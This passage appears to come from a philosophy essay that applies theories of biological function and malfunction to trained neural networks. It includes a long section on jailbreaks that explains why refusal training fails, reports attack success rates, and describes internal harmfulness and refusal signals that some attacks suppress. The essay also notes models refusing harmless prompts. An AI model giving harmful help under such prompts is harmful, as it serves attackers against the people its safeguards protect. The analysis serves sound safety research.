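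Dong and Piccinini think this gets the order wrong, because selection can favour an effect only if it is already useful. They suggest that a contribution is a function when it is regular and important enough for natural selection to act on it. They also say that when a bacterium acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance from another bacterium, resistance is a function of that gene at once. Hundertmark answers that the gene has its own history of selection, which seems right. The gene is new to its host, but it exists because earlier copies did the same job. The same is true of a downloaded network on its first day of use at a new company.

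The mutation for digesting sugar is a better example for the critics. They rely on the intuition that it has a function on its first day, and several theories are meant to respect that intuition by defining functions without history. Garson replies that these theories rely on history too. In Boorse's theory, an organ's function is its typical contribution to survival and reproduction. To allow for a disease that affects everyone, Boorse has to assess what is typical over more than "a lifetime or two". John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter define a function as a tendency to help the organism in its natural habitat. But if the Arctic ice melted suddenly, they would still count the ice as the polar bear's natural habitat for a while. Garson suspects that "natural habitat" means wherever the species has recently thrived.

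Conley disputes Garson's reading of Boorse. Even if Garson is right about both theories, his reply does not settle whether a trait can have a function when it first appears. Garson accepts that Bigelow and Pargetter can give a function to a flour beetle's new mutation for resisting a pesticide, because flour beetles have a history even though the mutation has none. The critics may therefore need some history, but not the trait's own. Garson argues separately that a trait's first benefit is just luck.

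The disagreement is partly about what functions are supposed to explain. Digesting the new sugar helps explain how the bacterium survives today, but it cannot explain why the first mutation occurred. The selected-effects theory also handles malfunction better. Suppose one of the bacterium's offspring digests the sugar only half as well. It is hard to call that offspring defective when only one ancestor has ever done better, and did so by chance.

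The intuition that the first instance of something can already have a function is much stronger for artefacts. Artiga observes that most philosophers would say the first zipper already had the function of fastening clothes. Its inventor had intended it to do so before it existed, whereas no one intended the bacterium to digest sugar. On Artiga's own theory, either an intention or a history of reproduction is enough to give an artefact a function, and the clearest cases have both. The intention must belong to someone with some control over the object, so a person at home can't make the Eiffel Tower a bird's nest just by thinking of it as one.

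### The chameleon on the painted fence

Some new effects seem to have a function from the start even though nobody intended them. For example, a chameleon might climb onto a fence painted a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever encountered, and turn the same brown. The match is not an accident, even though none of its ancestors was ever that colour and so selection cannot have favoured it.

Millikan explains the case in three steps. The first concerns the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. In ancestral chameleons this mechanism produced many colours, but under a more general description it always made the skin match whatever was underneath. It therefore has a *relational function*, meaning that it is supposed to produce something that bears a certain relation to something else.

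When the chameleon is on the fence, the mechanism also has the *adapted function* of turning the skin this particular brown. An adapted function is what a relational function requires in the circumstances. The adaptor is whatever sets those circumstances, here the colour of the fence.

The brown skin itself then has a *derived function*, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. It inherits this from the pigment mechanism, which is supposed to hide the chameleon by making its skin match. As Roloff spells out, a product inherits only those functions that its producer performs by means of the product. (Roloff also notes that real chameleons may change colour partly to signal to one another, but the example works just as well if they don't.)

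A behaviour can therefore be new and still be what a mechanism is supposed to produce. A mechanism can also malfunction when the behaviour it should produce is new. If damaged pigment cells leave the chameleon bright green on the brown fence, its colour-changing mechanism is malfunctioning, even though no chameleon has ever matched that fence.

The same reasoning applies to learning. A baby sea otter learns to eat what its mother eats, which may be sea urchins or abalone. In Millikan's view, the learning mechanism has the relational function of making the young otter eat whatever its mother eats, and the habit of eating urchins has a derived function. A training algorithm could be similar, since people use it to produce networks that fit whatever examples they supply. This would explain how one algorithm can give different networks different functions.

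How far a relational function extends depends on how the mechanism works. An adding machine does the same thing when it gives 10 for 7 and 3 as when it gives 138 for 59 and 79, so Millikan wants to describe its function in the most general terms that explain its success, as producing the sum. But if the machine looked up every answer in a stored chart, no general principle would be at work, and a relational description would be wrong. In Sober's biological example, fruit flies that live in great heat for many generations evolve thick skins, which would also protect them from cold. Because the skins work by insulation in both cases, Millikan agrees with Sober that their function is to insulate, not just to keep out heat.

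Garson objects that derived functions are a cumbersome addition to the theory, which first denies functions to things that do not reproduce and then grants them functions in another way. Roloff answers that they add nothing, because adapted and derived functions only redescribe a relational function together with its circumstances. Anyone who accepts that the pigment mechanism is supposed to match the background has therefore already accepted them. Garson's own theory would include them too, since an item that persists because of what it does can also have a relational function. This convincingly answers the charge that they are ad hoc.

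Garson also doubts that derived functions can account for anything very new. A honeybee dances to tell other bees where to find nectar, and it can dance at an angle no bee has used before, but no bee dance will ever be about communism. Roloff replies that this is a limit of bee dances, not of derived functions. People may have a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they have just come across, which could produce a concept of democracy as easily as one of microwave ovens. Roloff concedes that a new trait has no derived function unless a mechanism with a function of its own produced it.

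A product can have a derived function even when its producer was working in odd conditions. Normally a rewarding experience releases dopamine, which strengthens the brain connections behind the behaviour that led to the reward. Drugs such as nicotine release dopamine directly, so they strengthen the connections behind drug-taking. Roloff argues that these connections still have derived functions, and that the mechanism that strengthened them is not malfunctioning, any more than a coffee machine is when someone forgets to add coffee. A network that learned to drive in circles because of a faulty game score would be a similar case, though it is less clear whether the network is supposed to "drive in circles" or "win races".

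### Four questions about a new behaviour

These distinctions suggest an order in which to examine any new behaviour.

1. Does the item have a defect of its own? If a defect stops it from performing a function it already has, it is malfunctioning.
2. Were the conditions Normal? If a sound item failed because something was missing that explained its past successes, this is non-performance without malfunction.
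3. Does the behaviour follow from a general function applied to a new case? If it does, the behaviour is new but the function is old, as with the chameleon on the fence.
4. Has the new effect since been the reason why the item was kept or copied? If it has, the item has acquired a novel function. If not, the effect is accidental, although someone may still find a use for it.

It makes sense to look for defects first, because a broken item can do something that looks like a new skill. Asking about general functions before retention avoids treating each new shade of a chameleon's skin as an accident. All four questions are worth asking even after one has produced an answer, because more than one answer can apply. For example, a stopped clock is malfunctioning, but it may also acquire a decorative function if a café keeps it because customers like how it looks.

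The first two questions have familiar answers for the CoinRun agent when someone has moved the coin. The agent has no defect, and if one of its functions is to reach the coin, running past it is non-performance.

The chameleon's mechanism has the adapted function of matching this fence because ancestral chameleons sat on many different backgrounds, and selection favoured a mechanism whose output changed with the background. Even an agent for reaching coins would not thereby have the adapted function of reaching *this* coin, because the coin's place never varied in training, so training never favoured moves that changed with it. The agent also differs from the flies with thick skins. The insulation that protects a fly from heat would also protect it from cold, but what explains the agent's success in training would not get it to a coin halfway along a level.

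The agent can cross terrain it has never encountered, and this ability follows from a general function, because the obstacles varied throughout its training. Its route through a new level is like the chameleon's new shade of brown. Carrying on past the coin is a by-product of this ability, and so far nobody has kept the agent because it does this.

Suppose the studio starts using the agent to check its levels. At first this is only a new use, like putting a plate under a plant, although it gives the agent a deployment function. Later the studio compares ten versions of the agent, deletes those that stop for coins, and copies the rest to all its computers. The copies now exist partly because they continue to the end of the level whether or not they pass a coin, so doing that has become a new function.

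The standard for judging the agent has changed, although its weights have not. If a flipped digit makes one of the copies turn back for coins, that copy is malfunctioning, even though the people who trained the original would have been pleased with it.

This case also fits Garson's theory better than training does, because the ten versions were a population competing for a place on the studio's computers. If the studio had kept the agent only as an exhibit for new staff, and its designers happened to run it on their levels every day, checking levels would have remained a system function, like standing on chairs.

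The language model succeeds. A user invents a card game, types out the rules and a finished hand, and asks who won. The model names the right player, although its training text never described this game. It has no defect, and there is no failure for unusual conditions to explain.

Whether the answer follows from a general function depends on how the model arrived at it. Training may have favoured the model's weights because they applied whatever rules a text contained to the case that followed. The model would then have a relational function, with the user's rules as the adaptor, and naming this winner would be an adapted function. But the model may simply have named the last player mentioned, because that player usually won the games in its training text. Its correct answer would then be an accident. The user could test this by changing the rules so that someone else wins, much as one might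 move the chameleon to another surface. If the model's answer changes to fit the new rules over many such trials, it is probably applying them.

### Where the questions give no answer

Malfunctions are easiest to tell apart from new functions in networks that exist in many copies. Engineers can compare a suspect copy with an intact one to look for a defect, and a company's records may show why it kept one version and deleted another. Biologists rarely have such good evidence about why a trait spread.

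The problem of first appearances is also less troubling during training. If an adjustment happens to give a network a useful new ability, the ability is an accident only until later adjustments preserve it because it is useful, at least on a theory that lets a trait gain a function by being retained. After deployment the weights usually stay fixed, so a new behaviour remains an accident until people start choosing between copies because of it.

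The question about general functions is harder to answer for a large language model, because its function could be to apply the rules in a text or, more generally, to continue the text plausibly. On the more general description, a plausible wrong answer about the card game performs the function as well as the right answer does, which is another case of functional indeterminacy. Millikan's advice to use the most general principle that explains past success does not help much when nobody knows what that principle is.

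The question of why people kept a model may not have a definite answer either. Developers keep a popular model for thousands of reasons, and a habit such as ending its answers with a question may have pleased a few customers without deciding whether the model was kept. Biology has the same difficulty, since several effects can together cause a trait to spread when none would have been enough alone. Millikan recommends not asking how small a contribution an effect can make and still be one of the trait's functions, because no answer would serve any theoretical purpose.

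## Jailbreaks: refusal training that fails under hostile prompts

Refusal is one of the habits that developers deliberately give a language model. After pre-training, they train most chatbots to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack on a refused prompt P as submitting a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an answer to P. The attack succeeds if the answer is on topic, whether or not it is accurate.

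### Why refusal training fails

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict, so that refusing goes against much of the model's other training. The second is *mismatched generalization*. Pre-training covers far more ground than safety training, so a model can understand and answer kinds of request that its safety training never included, and its refusals may not extend to them.

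The researchers tested the explanations by using them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tried, including all 32 taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests. This is good evidence for the explanations, but it is indirect because the researchers could not look inside either model.

They also argue that making models larger will not solve the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, withstood some of the attacks only because it could not understand the prompts. The more kinds of prompts a model can understand, the more its safety training has to cover.

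Later work has mostly supported both explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that safety training applies to a narrower range of situations than models' abilities do. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, develops the idea of competing aims and argues that training gives models shallow dispositions but no way to weigh them against each other.

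However, methods for training models to resist attacks continued to improve during 2025, and developers now combine several safeguards in case one fails, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes tests of how much it would cost an attacker to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The attempts failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. But a product's safeguards can include separate filters, so a good result does not show that the model's own disposition to refuse has become more general.

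### Has the disposition to refuse malfunctioned?

Suppose that refusing is one of the model's functions, since the weights that produce refusals persisted partly because they did so. A jailbreak would then be a malfunction only if something in the model were defective, so that it could not refuse even a plainly worded harmful request. The model usually has no such defect, because the prompt doesn't change any weights and the same copy will refuse the plain request in a new conversation.

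It seems better to treat a hostile prompt as part of the model's surroundings than as something like poison. Poison makes a stomach malfunction by damaging it, but the prompt changes nothing in the model's stored copy. The prompt does go on affecting the model, which processes the whole conversation as it writes. If the model then complied with plain requests that it would normally refuse, its refusals would be disabled for as long as the conversation lasted. Anyone who attributes the function to the running conversation could call that a temporary malfunction.

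Evidence from inside models bears on this too. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied two internal signals, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. Each corresponds to a direction *v* in the space of the network's activity, which they found by comparing 300 harmful prompts with 300 harmless ones:

*v* = average activity on harmful prompts − average activity on harmless prompts

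They then scaled *v* to length 1. They measured harmfulness at the end of the user's request and refusal after it, just before the reply begins. Earlier researchers had shown that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so this direction affects behaviour.

Successful attacks affected these signals in different ways. One left the harmfulness signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Another suppressed the harmfulness signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal stayed active, so an active refusal signal evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. A third suppressed both signals.

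If the harmfulness signal is missing, the parts that turn recognition of harm into refusal have no input to act on, like the later layers of a network whose first layer is ruined. The best candidate for a malfunction is therefore an attack that leaves recognition intact but still prevents refusal. Even in that case, the refusal mechanism works again once the prompt is removed.

Both signals came back while the model was writing its harmful answer, but only weakly in the case where the attack had suppressed both. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it, but too late to change course. Millière cites evidence that this kind of training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If so, training hardly ever favoured stopping halfway, and a model that carries on has not lost an ability that its predecessors had, so its failure to stop would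 not be a broken link between recognising and refusing. The CoinRun agent is similar, because its training never required it to look for a coin.

### The cuckoo in the nest

A reed warbler feeds the chicks that beg in its nest. If a cuckoo has laid an egg there, the cuckoo chick hatches, pushes the warbler's own eggs out, and begs with a rapid call that sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. The warbler keeps bringing insects, even when the chick is much bigger than the warbler.

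The warbler's feeding behaviour isn't defective. It helped ancestral warblers breed because the chicks in their nests were usually their own, and the cuckoo has removed that Normal condition. Cofnas would probably class this as misrepresentation, like insects mistaking solar panels for water. But nobody designed solar panels to attract insects, whereas selection favoured the cuckoo's call because it makes warblers feed cuckoos, and the call performs that function by keeping the feeding behaviour from helping warblers breed.

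A jailbreak is a case of this kind only if refusals in training depended on some regularity that the hostile prompt lacks, such as the usual wording of harmful requests, and the model's refusal mechanism still responds to that regularity as it always did. Mismatched generalization is the first condition. The attacks that suppressed the harmfulness signal are consistent with the second but don't prove it. When the request is made plainly, the regularity is present again and the model refuses. This is the most convincing account of jailbreaks that succeed because safety training never covered anything like them.

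The attacker's intentions make no difference to the state of the model. If a child typed the same words by accident, the model would respond in the same way. What an attacker changes is how often the failure occurs. Suppose that each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is about 99.3%. Millière makes the same point by comparing jailbreaks with guessing passwords. A model can therefore refuse almost every harmful request it ordinarily gets and still be easy for a determined person to jailbreak.

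### Following instructions at the expense of refusing

A jailbroken model could be performing its function of following instructions instead of its function of refusing. Similarly, a runner's digestion slows while the body sends blood to the muscles, but the body as a whole is doing what selection favoured.

This would require that training favoured both dispositions without settling which should take priority, and that the prompt activates both. Millière believes these conditions hold. People can weigh conflicting duties, as when someone breaks a promise to prevent an accident, but he argues that a model simply follows whichever disposition the prompt's wording activates more strongly.

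People can be manipulated this way too. Fraudsters exploit an employee's wish to help a colleague, especially when the employee is tired or in a hurry. But someone with time to think can ask what would happen if they refused. Writing out their reasoning before answering may help models do the same, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons this way, resisted jailbreaks better than the older GPT-4 on one test. But Millière found that another reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, sometimes included a safety concern in its reasoning but still gave the harmful answer.

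The comparison with the runner overlooks how refusal was trained. A harmful request is itself an instruction, so whenever training rewarded a refusal, it rewarded refusing over following an instruction. The disposition to refuse persisted because it overrode instruction-following in such cases. When it doesn't, the model has failed to do something it was supposed to do, at least if the case resembles those in training. The runner's stomach is different because selection favoured bodies that put running ahead of digestion in an emergency.

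A model that refused every request would be useless, so training has to set a boundary between requests to answer and requests to decline. It sets that boundary only for requests like those it includes. Competing aims therefore often can't explain a jailbreak without mismatched generalization. The aims compete in every harmful request, and the hostile prompt succeeds because it makes them compete in a form that training did not cover.

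### Misuse by the person at the keyboard

On Baker's definition, an artefact malfunctions only if a competent operator is trying to use it for its intended purpose. An attacker is not trying to do that, so a jailbreak would be misuse, like opening a tin of paint with a chisel.

This classification depends on what the developers designed the model for, and it is compatible with almost any internal mechanism. Developers hire people to attack their models and train the models on the results, so they plainly intend refusals to withstand at least some hostile users. The classification would be right if they had meant the model only for people acting in good faith, had included no hostile prompts in its training, and had told their customers so.

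Baker's condition should not be applied to the attacker, as the example of a lock shows. A burglar isn't trying to use the lock for its intended purpose, but if any key opens it, the lock is defective. The operator is the householder, who uses the lock to keep burglars out. Likewise, the operator of a chatbot's safeguards is the company that deploys it, and stopping attackers is one of the safeguards' purposes. A cheap padlock has not malfunctioned if an expert opens it after an hour's work, and how bad a failure of the safeguards is similarly depends on which attacks the company designed them to withstand.

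A jailbreak can therefore be both misuse and, by the standard of intended purpose, a malfunction. A jailbroken chatbot that helps a criminal fits two official categories, malicious use and malfunctions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* explains that malfunctions include systems operating outside their intended parameters.

### Jailbreaks and misgeneralized goals

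The online post *jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* argues that jailbreaks are a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Safety training was meant to teach the rule "don't help people cause serious harm". The model instead learned something that makes it refuse on prompts like those in training but not on others, even though it understands the rule.

One commenter replied that being fooled is not the same as having the wrong aims. A decent person whom someone tricks into doing harm may have perfectly good values and a false belief. The post's defenders answered that many jailbreaks don't depend on any false belief, because the model can tell that the request is harmful. Chua and colleagues' results give each side something. Some attacks suppress the harmfulness signal at the prompt, which looks like being fooled, but one leaves it intact, and the signal returns in all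 cases during the answer. (A signal that distinguishes harmful text from harmless text is not necessarily a belief that helping would be wrong.)

Another commenter thought the question was badly put, arguing that a language model can simulate many characters and that some jailbreaks replace the well-behaved assistant with a different one. The assistant would still have good aims, but another character would be answering. This may describe the assistant fairly, but developers deploy the whole model, and the function of refusing belongs to the whole model.

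Like the CoinRun agent, a jailbroken chatbot stays competent while doing something its designers did not want. But the CoinRun agent fails in most levels where the coin is away from the end, so no one has to search for its failures. A well-trained chatbot fails on prompts that may be extremely rare in ordinary use, and attackers seek out those prompts because they cause failure. It is also harder to identify a rival goal in the chatbot, which may just be following instructions, as its developers usually want. A jailbroken chatbot also differs from a classifier that mislabels an altered photograph, because a successful jailbreak brings out an ability the model has.

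### When hostile prompts are in the training record

Developers often respond to jailbreaks with adversarial training, which adds hostile prompts to the training data. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 this way against one kind of attack. Attacks of that kind never succeeded, but the model also refused a harmless prompt of the same form. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests they tested, some other attack worked.

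*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports broader success with training models to treat a hostile version of a prompt as they would the plain one. Training a model's outputs this way cut jailbreaks sharply but sometimes made the model less helpful. Training its internal activity cut them less but sometimes made the model slightly more helpful. The paper's tentative explanation is that the internal method produces a detector that seldom mistakes a harmless prompt for a harmful one but misses some harmful ones.

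Once adversarial training has included hostile prompts of some kind, such prompts are no longer a departure from Normal conditions, so a failure on another prompt of that kind can't be explained by unfamiliar conditions. The failure still need not be a malfunction, just as a properly working image classifier can mislabel one blurry picture of a calf without malfunctioning.

Reed warblers face a similar problem. Cuckoos have parasitised them for so long that many warblers throw out eggs that look wrong. A warbler is defective if it cannot see differences obvious to other warblers, but not if it accepts a nearly perfect imitation, since rejecting eggs worked in the past only when the cuckoo's egg looked different. Warblers also sometimes throw out their own eggs, much as an overcautious model refuses harmless requests.

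A model trained against enough kinds of attack might acquire the general function of refusing harmful requests however they are worded, as the case of the agent trained on a thousand kinds of terrain suggests. But attackers, unlike terrain, adapt to the model. They look for whatever the latest training left out, much as selection favours cuckoo eggs that warblers fail to notice. New attacks may therefore keep differing from old ones in the respects that matter for refusal.

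Chua and colleagues' remedy changes the verdict in a more interesting way. They trained models so that the signals for harmfulness and refusal occur together. On harmful prompts the training lowers

max(0, *m* − *p*₁) + max(0, *m* − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ measure how closely the network's activity matches the two directions, and *m* is the level they have to reach. It applies a similar penalty to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Across four kinds of attack, the average success rate fell to less than a quarter of what it had been, in both of the main models they tested. A model with this training has been selected partly for connecting recognition with refusal after an answer has begun. If a copy later lost that connection, it would have lost something that training favoured.

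A model made robust by adversarial training comes closest to malfunctioning when later training weakens its ability to refuse. Millière notes that this can happen even when the new training examples are harmless. Suppose a hospital trains a robust model on its appointment letters, and the model then starts answering requests it used to refuse, even without a hostile prompt. By the historical standard this is a malfunction, or very nearly one, because the model's predecessor could refuse those requests and the loss is a by-product of training for something else, as it may be in the model fine-tuned on insecure code.

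### Conflicting norms from two stages of training

If both pre-training and safety training confer functions, one output can satisfy one function and violate another. Garson reports a similar objection in biology to his generalized theory, which accepts selection within a lifetime as well as across generations. Fagerberg argues that this theory yields conflicting norms. Antibodies evolved to attack foreign particles, but some multiply within a patient's body because they bind to the patient's own healthy tissue. On Garson's theory, attacking that tissue becomes their function, even though it is also a dysfunction given what antibodies evolved to do.

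This is odder than having two functions and performing only one. A fiddler crab's big claw, for example, may impress rivals but be too weak to fight with. The claw then succeeds at one thing and fails at another, whereas the same effect of the antibody is both a success and a failure.

Garson accepts that his theory allows contradictory functions, and he finds this interesting. He sees no reason for a theory of functions to rule them out, just as a theory of how people form beliefs should allow for someone with contradictory beliefs. He adds that the traditional theory also allows them, because selection can act at several levels. In water striders, for example, it may favour sexual aggression in individuals and disfavour it in groups. These replies show that conflicting functions are no special reason to reject his theory, but they leave open what to say about an item that has them.

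Two stages of training can produce the same kind of conflict between functions. Pre-training favoured weights that continue a text plausibly, and safety training favoured weights that decline harmful requests. If a hostile prompt makes a harmful answer the most plausible continuation, a model that gives this answer performs the first function but not the second. If the model is working properly, this is milder than the antibody's case, because the model only fails to perform a function and does not malfunction. But if a flipped digit in the weights left a copy of the model fluent and unable to refuse anything, its harmful answers would be both successful continuations and symptoms of a malfunction.

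Biologists could avoid the contradiction by treating functions from evolution and functions from a single lifetime as different kinds, each with its own sense of "supposed to". That is less plausible for a network, because both training stages use gradient descent on the same weights and differ mainly in the data and the loss.

Another possibility is to rank the functions by date. Garson describes the traditional theory as assigning a trait the function that selection favoured *recently*. Safety training comes after pre-training, so refusing would take priority. However, developers often keep the earlier pressure going. Wei and colleagues point out that the later training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, also rewarded staying close to the pre-trained model and predicting ordinary text well. Roughly, it maximized

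reward − β × (distance from the pre-trained model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

where β and γ are numbers that the developers chose. Both functions are then recent. The formula sets a rate of exchange between them, but it ranks neither first, and training applied it only to the prompts it used.

Ranking functions by date also has an awkward result. If someone retrains a model to comply with every request, complying becomes its most recent function. If an engineer then restores the refusals by editing the network directly, with no further training, the repaired model is failing at what it is now supposed to do. Garson could accept this, since "supposed to" has no moral sense here. The original developers would say that refusing always mattered more, but they would be ranking the functions by their own purposes, and the person who retrained the model could do the same and rank complying first.

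## Whether the possibility of malfunction is the right test

Deciding which of a model's functions comes first assumes that the model has functions, and a sceptic can challenge that assumption without examining any particular failure.

1. Only something that could malfunction has a proper function.
2. A trained network only ever does what its history fixed.
3. A trained network therefore cannot malfunction.
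4. A trained network therefore has no proper function.

The first premise has wide support. Barandiaran illustrates it with a planet whose orbit becomes unstable. The planet does nothing wrong, because nothing about planets sets a course they ought to keep. If hearts could not malfunction either, saying that their function is to pump would add nothing to a description of what they do. Millikan reasons similarly about the accidental duplicate of a living person.

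The second premise can seem obvious. The starting values, the data and the training algorithm determined the weights, and the weights and the picture determine the label. When the cow-and-camel network labels a cow on a beach as a camel, every step of the calculation is still as training made it.

The corrupted copy, in which a cosmic ray has flipped a digit, seems to show that networks can still malfunction. But the sceptic can answer that the cosmic ray is also part of the copy's history, so even this copy does only what its history fixed. This answer shows that the premise is ambiguous.

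### Two senses of "fixed by history"

An item's history can cause what it does, and it can also set what the item is supposed to do. An infection may have caused a heart to beat feebly, while selection among its owner's ancestors gave it the function of pumping. The diseased heart does what its history, including the infection, caused it to do. If that ruled out malfunction, no heart would ever have malfunctioned, and by the first premise no heart would have a function. (Davies does deny that hearts malfunction, but he argues from how the theory sorts hearts into types, not from the fact that their failures have causes.) Anyone who wants to deny functions to networks but not to hearts must therefore rely on history's second role, setting what an item is supposed to do.

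In the second sense, the premise becomes "a trained network only ever does what its history set it to do". The corrupted copy is a counterexample, because the cosmic ray changed what the copy does without changing what training had favoured. Restricting the premise to undamaged networks doesn't help. Undamaged hearts don't malfunction either, but they could, and the first premise requires only that malfunction be possible.

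The sceptic might do better to start from a difference between training and evolution. A heart gets its function from its ancestors' success and its condition from its own life, so it can easily end up unable to perform its function. In a network, the same process shapes the weights and, on Butlin's account, gives them their functions. Perhaps, then, whatever training made the network do is also what training selected it to do, at least until something damages the network.

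But training gives a network many dispositions that training did not select. The final weights produce a label for every possible picture, including X-rays and random static, whereas only the labels for training pictures affected the loss. The network's response to a cow on a beach played no part in why training kept those weights. The network's function and its dispositions would coincide only if its function were to give whatever label its weights produce for every possible picture. Nothing in the training record supports such a broad function. Even on the training pictures, the weights that training kept usually got a few wrong.

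Neander's theory partly supports the sceptic's view. On that theory, training may have favoured answering "camel" to sand, which would make the answer on the beach correct. If the same were true of every off-distribution error, an intact network would never be wrong by the standard of its training. But even on Neander's theory, a healthy animal can be wrong.

### How a healthy toad can be wrong

Neander's main example is the toad. Collier (2018) explains in *Seeing Past Causes* that cells called T5.2 in a toad's brain fire when an earthworm crawls into view, and the toad tries to catch it. One group of cells excites the T5.2 cells and another inhibits them, and the balance between the two makes the T5.2 cells respond to worm-shaped things.

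An experimenter can also make these cells fire with an electrode. The toad's brain then signals a worm-like thing when none is there, although no part of the toad is broken. This is an error on Neander's theory, because the cells have the function of firing in response to worm-like things and the electrode made them fire instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her theory also seems to imply that a healthy person's visual system misrepresents when a colour-contrast illusion or unusual lighting makes it signal red and nothing red is present.

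On Neander's theory, toads make fewer errors than one might expect. Toads also attack a red earthworm that they find distasteful, and on her theory a toad that does so has seen correctly, since something worm-like was there. Collier argues that the firing of the cells means "prey" as well as "worm-like". The meaning "worm-like" explains how the toad's visual circuit works, and "prey" explains why snapping is a suitable response. On Collier's view, the toad is therefore right about the worm's form but wrong about its being prey. Neander and Collier disagree about which of a healthy toad's signals are false, but both accept that some are.

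The philosopher John Haugeland thought that biological norms could not allow this. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, discusses his example of a bird that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not. A healthy bird also rejects the occasional yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, because the bird's response can mean only what normally triggers it, the color yellow.

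Toribio replies that the response is right or wrong according to whether it helps the bird to forage. If the bird starves because it rejected good food, it has made an error even though nothing in it malfunctioned. She compares this to falling down a flight of twelve steps because an optical illusion made it look like ten. A fall caused by arthritis would instead involve a malfunction and no misrepresentation. She calls the error in the bird and illusion cases *mindless misrepresentation*.

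Haugeland's complaint is stronger against a richer kind of error. Toribio imagines a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris, has just learnt that Paris is larger than St Louis, and still asserts that St Louis is larger than London. People can ask him for his reasons and tell him he should have done better, but neither would make sense with the bird. Toribio thinks function-based theories have not explained this kind of error.

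The cow-and-camel network's error is mindless in Toribio's sense. The language model that worked out the right answer to a maths problem and then chose option A looks more like the logician, since its mistake is visible in its written reasoning. Probably no one could hold the model responsible for that mistake, but a proper function does not require responsibility, since toads and birds have proper functions without being responsible for their errors.

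### Errors that history cannot identify

A historical standard cannot identify every error, however. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, Mendelovici and Bourget's review of Neander's 2017 book, objects that her theory has no room for some cases of reliable misrepresentation, in which a system that is working properly gets something wrong in the same way every time. Colour vision may be an example. Perhaps the way surfaces reflect light reliably causes us to see them as having simple colour qualities that they lack. On Neander's theory, the experience would represent how the surfaces reflect light, and so be correct. *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* (2014) argues that function-based theories can accommodate most such cases, and that the rest are not objectionable.

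The dispute matters for networks because training labels can be consistently wrong. If every horse in the training set were labelled "cow", training would favour answering "cow" to horses. On a historical theory, that answer would not be an error, though the engineers would call it one. An answer is an error by the standard of training only if the present case differs in some way from the successes that set the standard. Answering "camel" to the cow on the beach meets this condition, at least on Millikan's approach, because the earlier successes with "camel" were responses to camels.

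Mendelovici and Bourget also raise a problem about states that never occurred during selection. On Neander's view, a system can represent new things if its function is to produce a range of states that mirrors a range of things in the world. Mendelovici and Bourget imagine a system with five states for acceleration. Selection has established that the first represents no acceleration, the second up to 1 m/s², and the fifth more than 5 m/s², but the third and fourth have never occurred. Because the states need not cover equal ranges of acceleration, the history is compatible with many ways of assigning values to those two. If the third state now occurs at 2 m/s², the history doesn't determine whether it is correct.

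An unfamiliar input might similarly put a network into an internal state that never arose in training. Training alone would then not determine whether the state was wrong. This problem does not affect the label "camel", which the network gave many times in training, but it could affect the internal states of a large model processing a very strange prompt.

### Mistakes that are not malfunctions

In *Biological mistake theory and the question of function*, David Oderberg and colleagues distinguish error from malfunction without relying on representation. They define a mistake as something an organism does that threatens its ability to act effectively in its environment, including its ability to survive, reproduce and flourish. A malfunction involves damage, disease or breakdown. A mere failure is something that happens to the organism, such as an avalanche crushing it.

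Oderberg and colleagues' best example is a broody hen that tries to hatch a golf ball. Hens cannot tell golf balls from eggs, so the hen is not malfunctioning, but it is still making a mistake. They call the mistake unavoidable because, as far as they know, nobody can train hens out of it, whereas a frog that mistimes its leap at an insect can do better next time. Mistakes and malfunctions can also overlap, as when a colour-blind person misjudges a colour.

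A selected-effects theorist can object that the hen is a familiar case of a sound animal not performing a function. Sitting on eggs normally hatches them, and here there is no egg. Oderberg and colleagues would reply that they are asking about the welfare of whole organisms, not about what particular traits are for. Their example is a polar bear dumped in the Sahara. On Garson's definition, its mechanisms for controlling body temperature are not malfunctioning, because they would work in the Arctic. Oderberg and colleagues think the bear is clearly malfunctioning in a sense that matters to its welfare.

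It seems better to divide the bear's decline into two stages. At first the bear is healthy but in the wrong place. Once the heat has damaged its organs so badly that they would fail even in the Arctic, Garson can also say that they are malfunctioning. So the bear is no reason to give up the distinction between malfunction and mismatch, even though its welfare suffers from the start.

A harder question is where mistake theory's standard comes from. Oderberg and colleagues regard effective action as irreducibly normative, whereas the selected-effects theory was meant to explain functional norms by historical facts. Anyone who wants such an explanation will think mistake theory assumes too much.

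Off-distribution errors are not strictly mistakes in this sense, because a network is not an organism and has no welfare for a wrong label to threaten. The standard for judging the network therefore has to come from its training or from people's purposes. The hen is otherwise a close parallel to the cow-and-camel network. Neither is broken, but neither can make the distinction that matters, and the network cannot learn to make it while its weights are frozen.

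### What is left of the first premise

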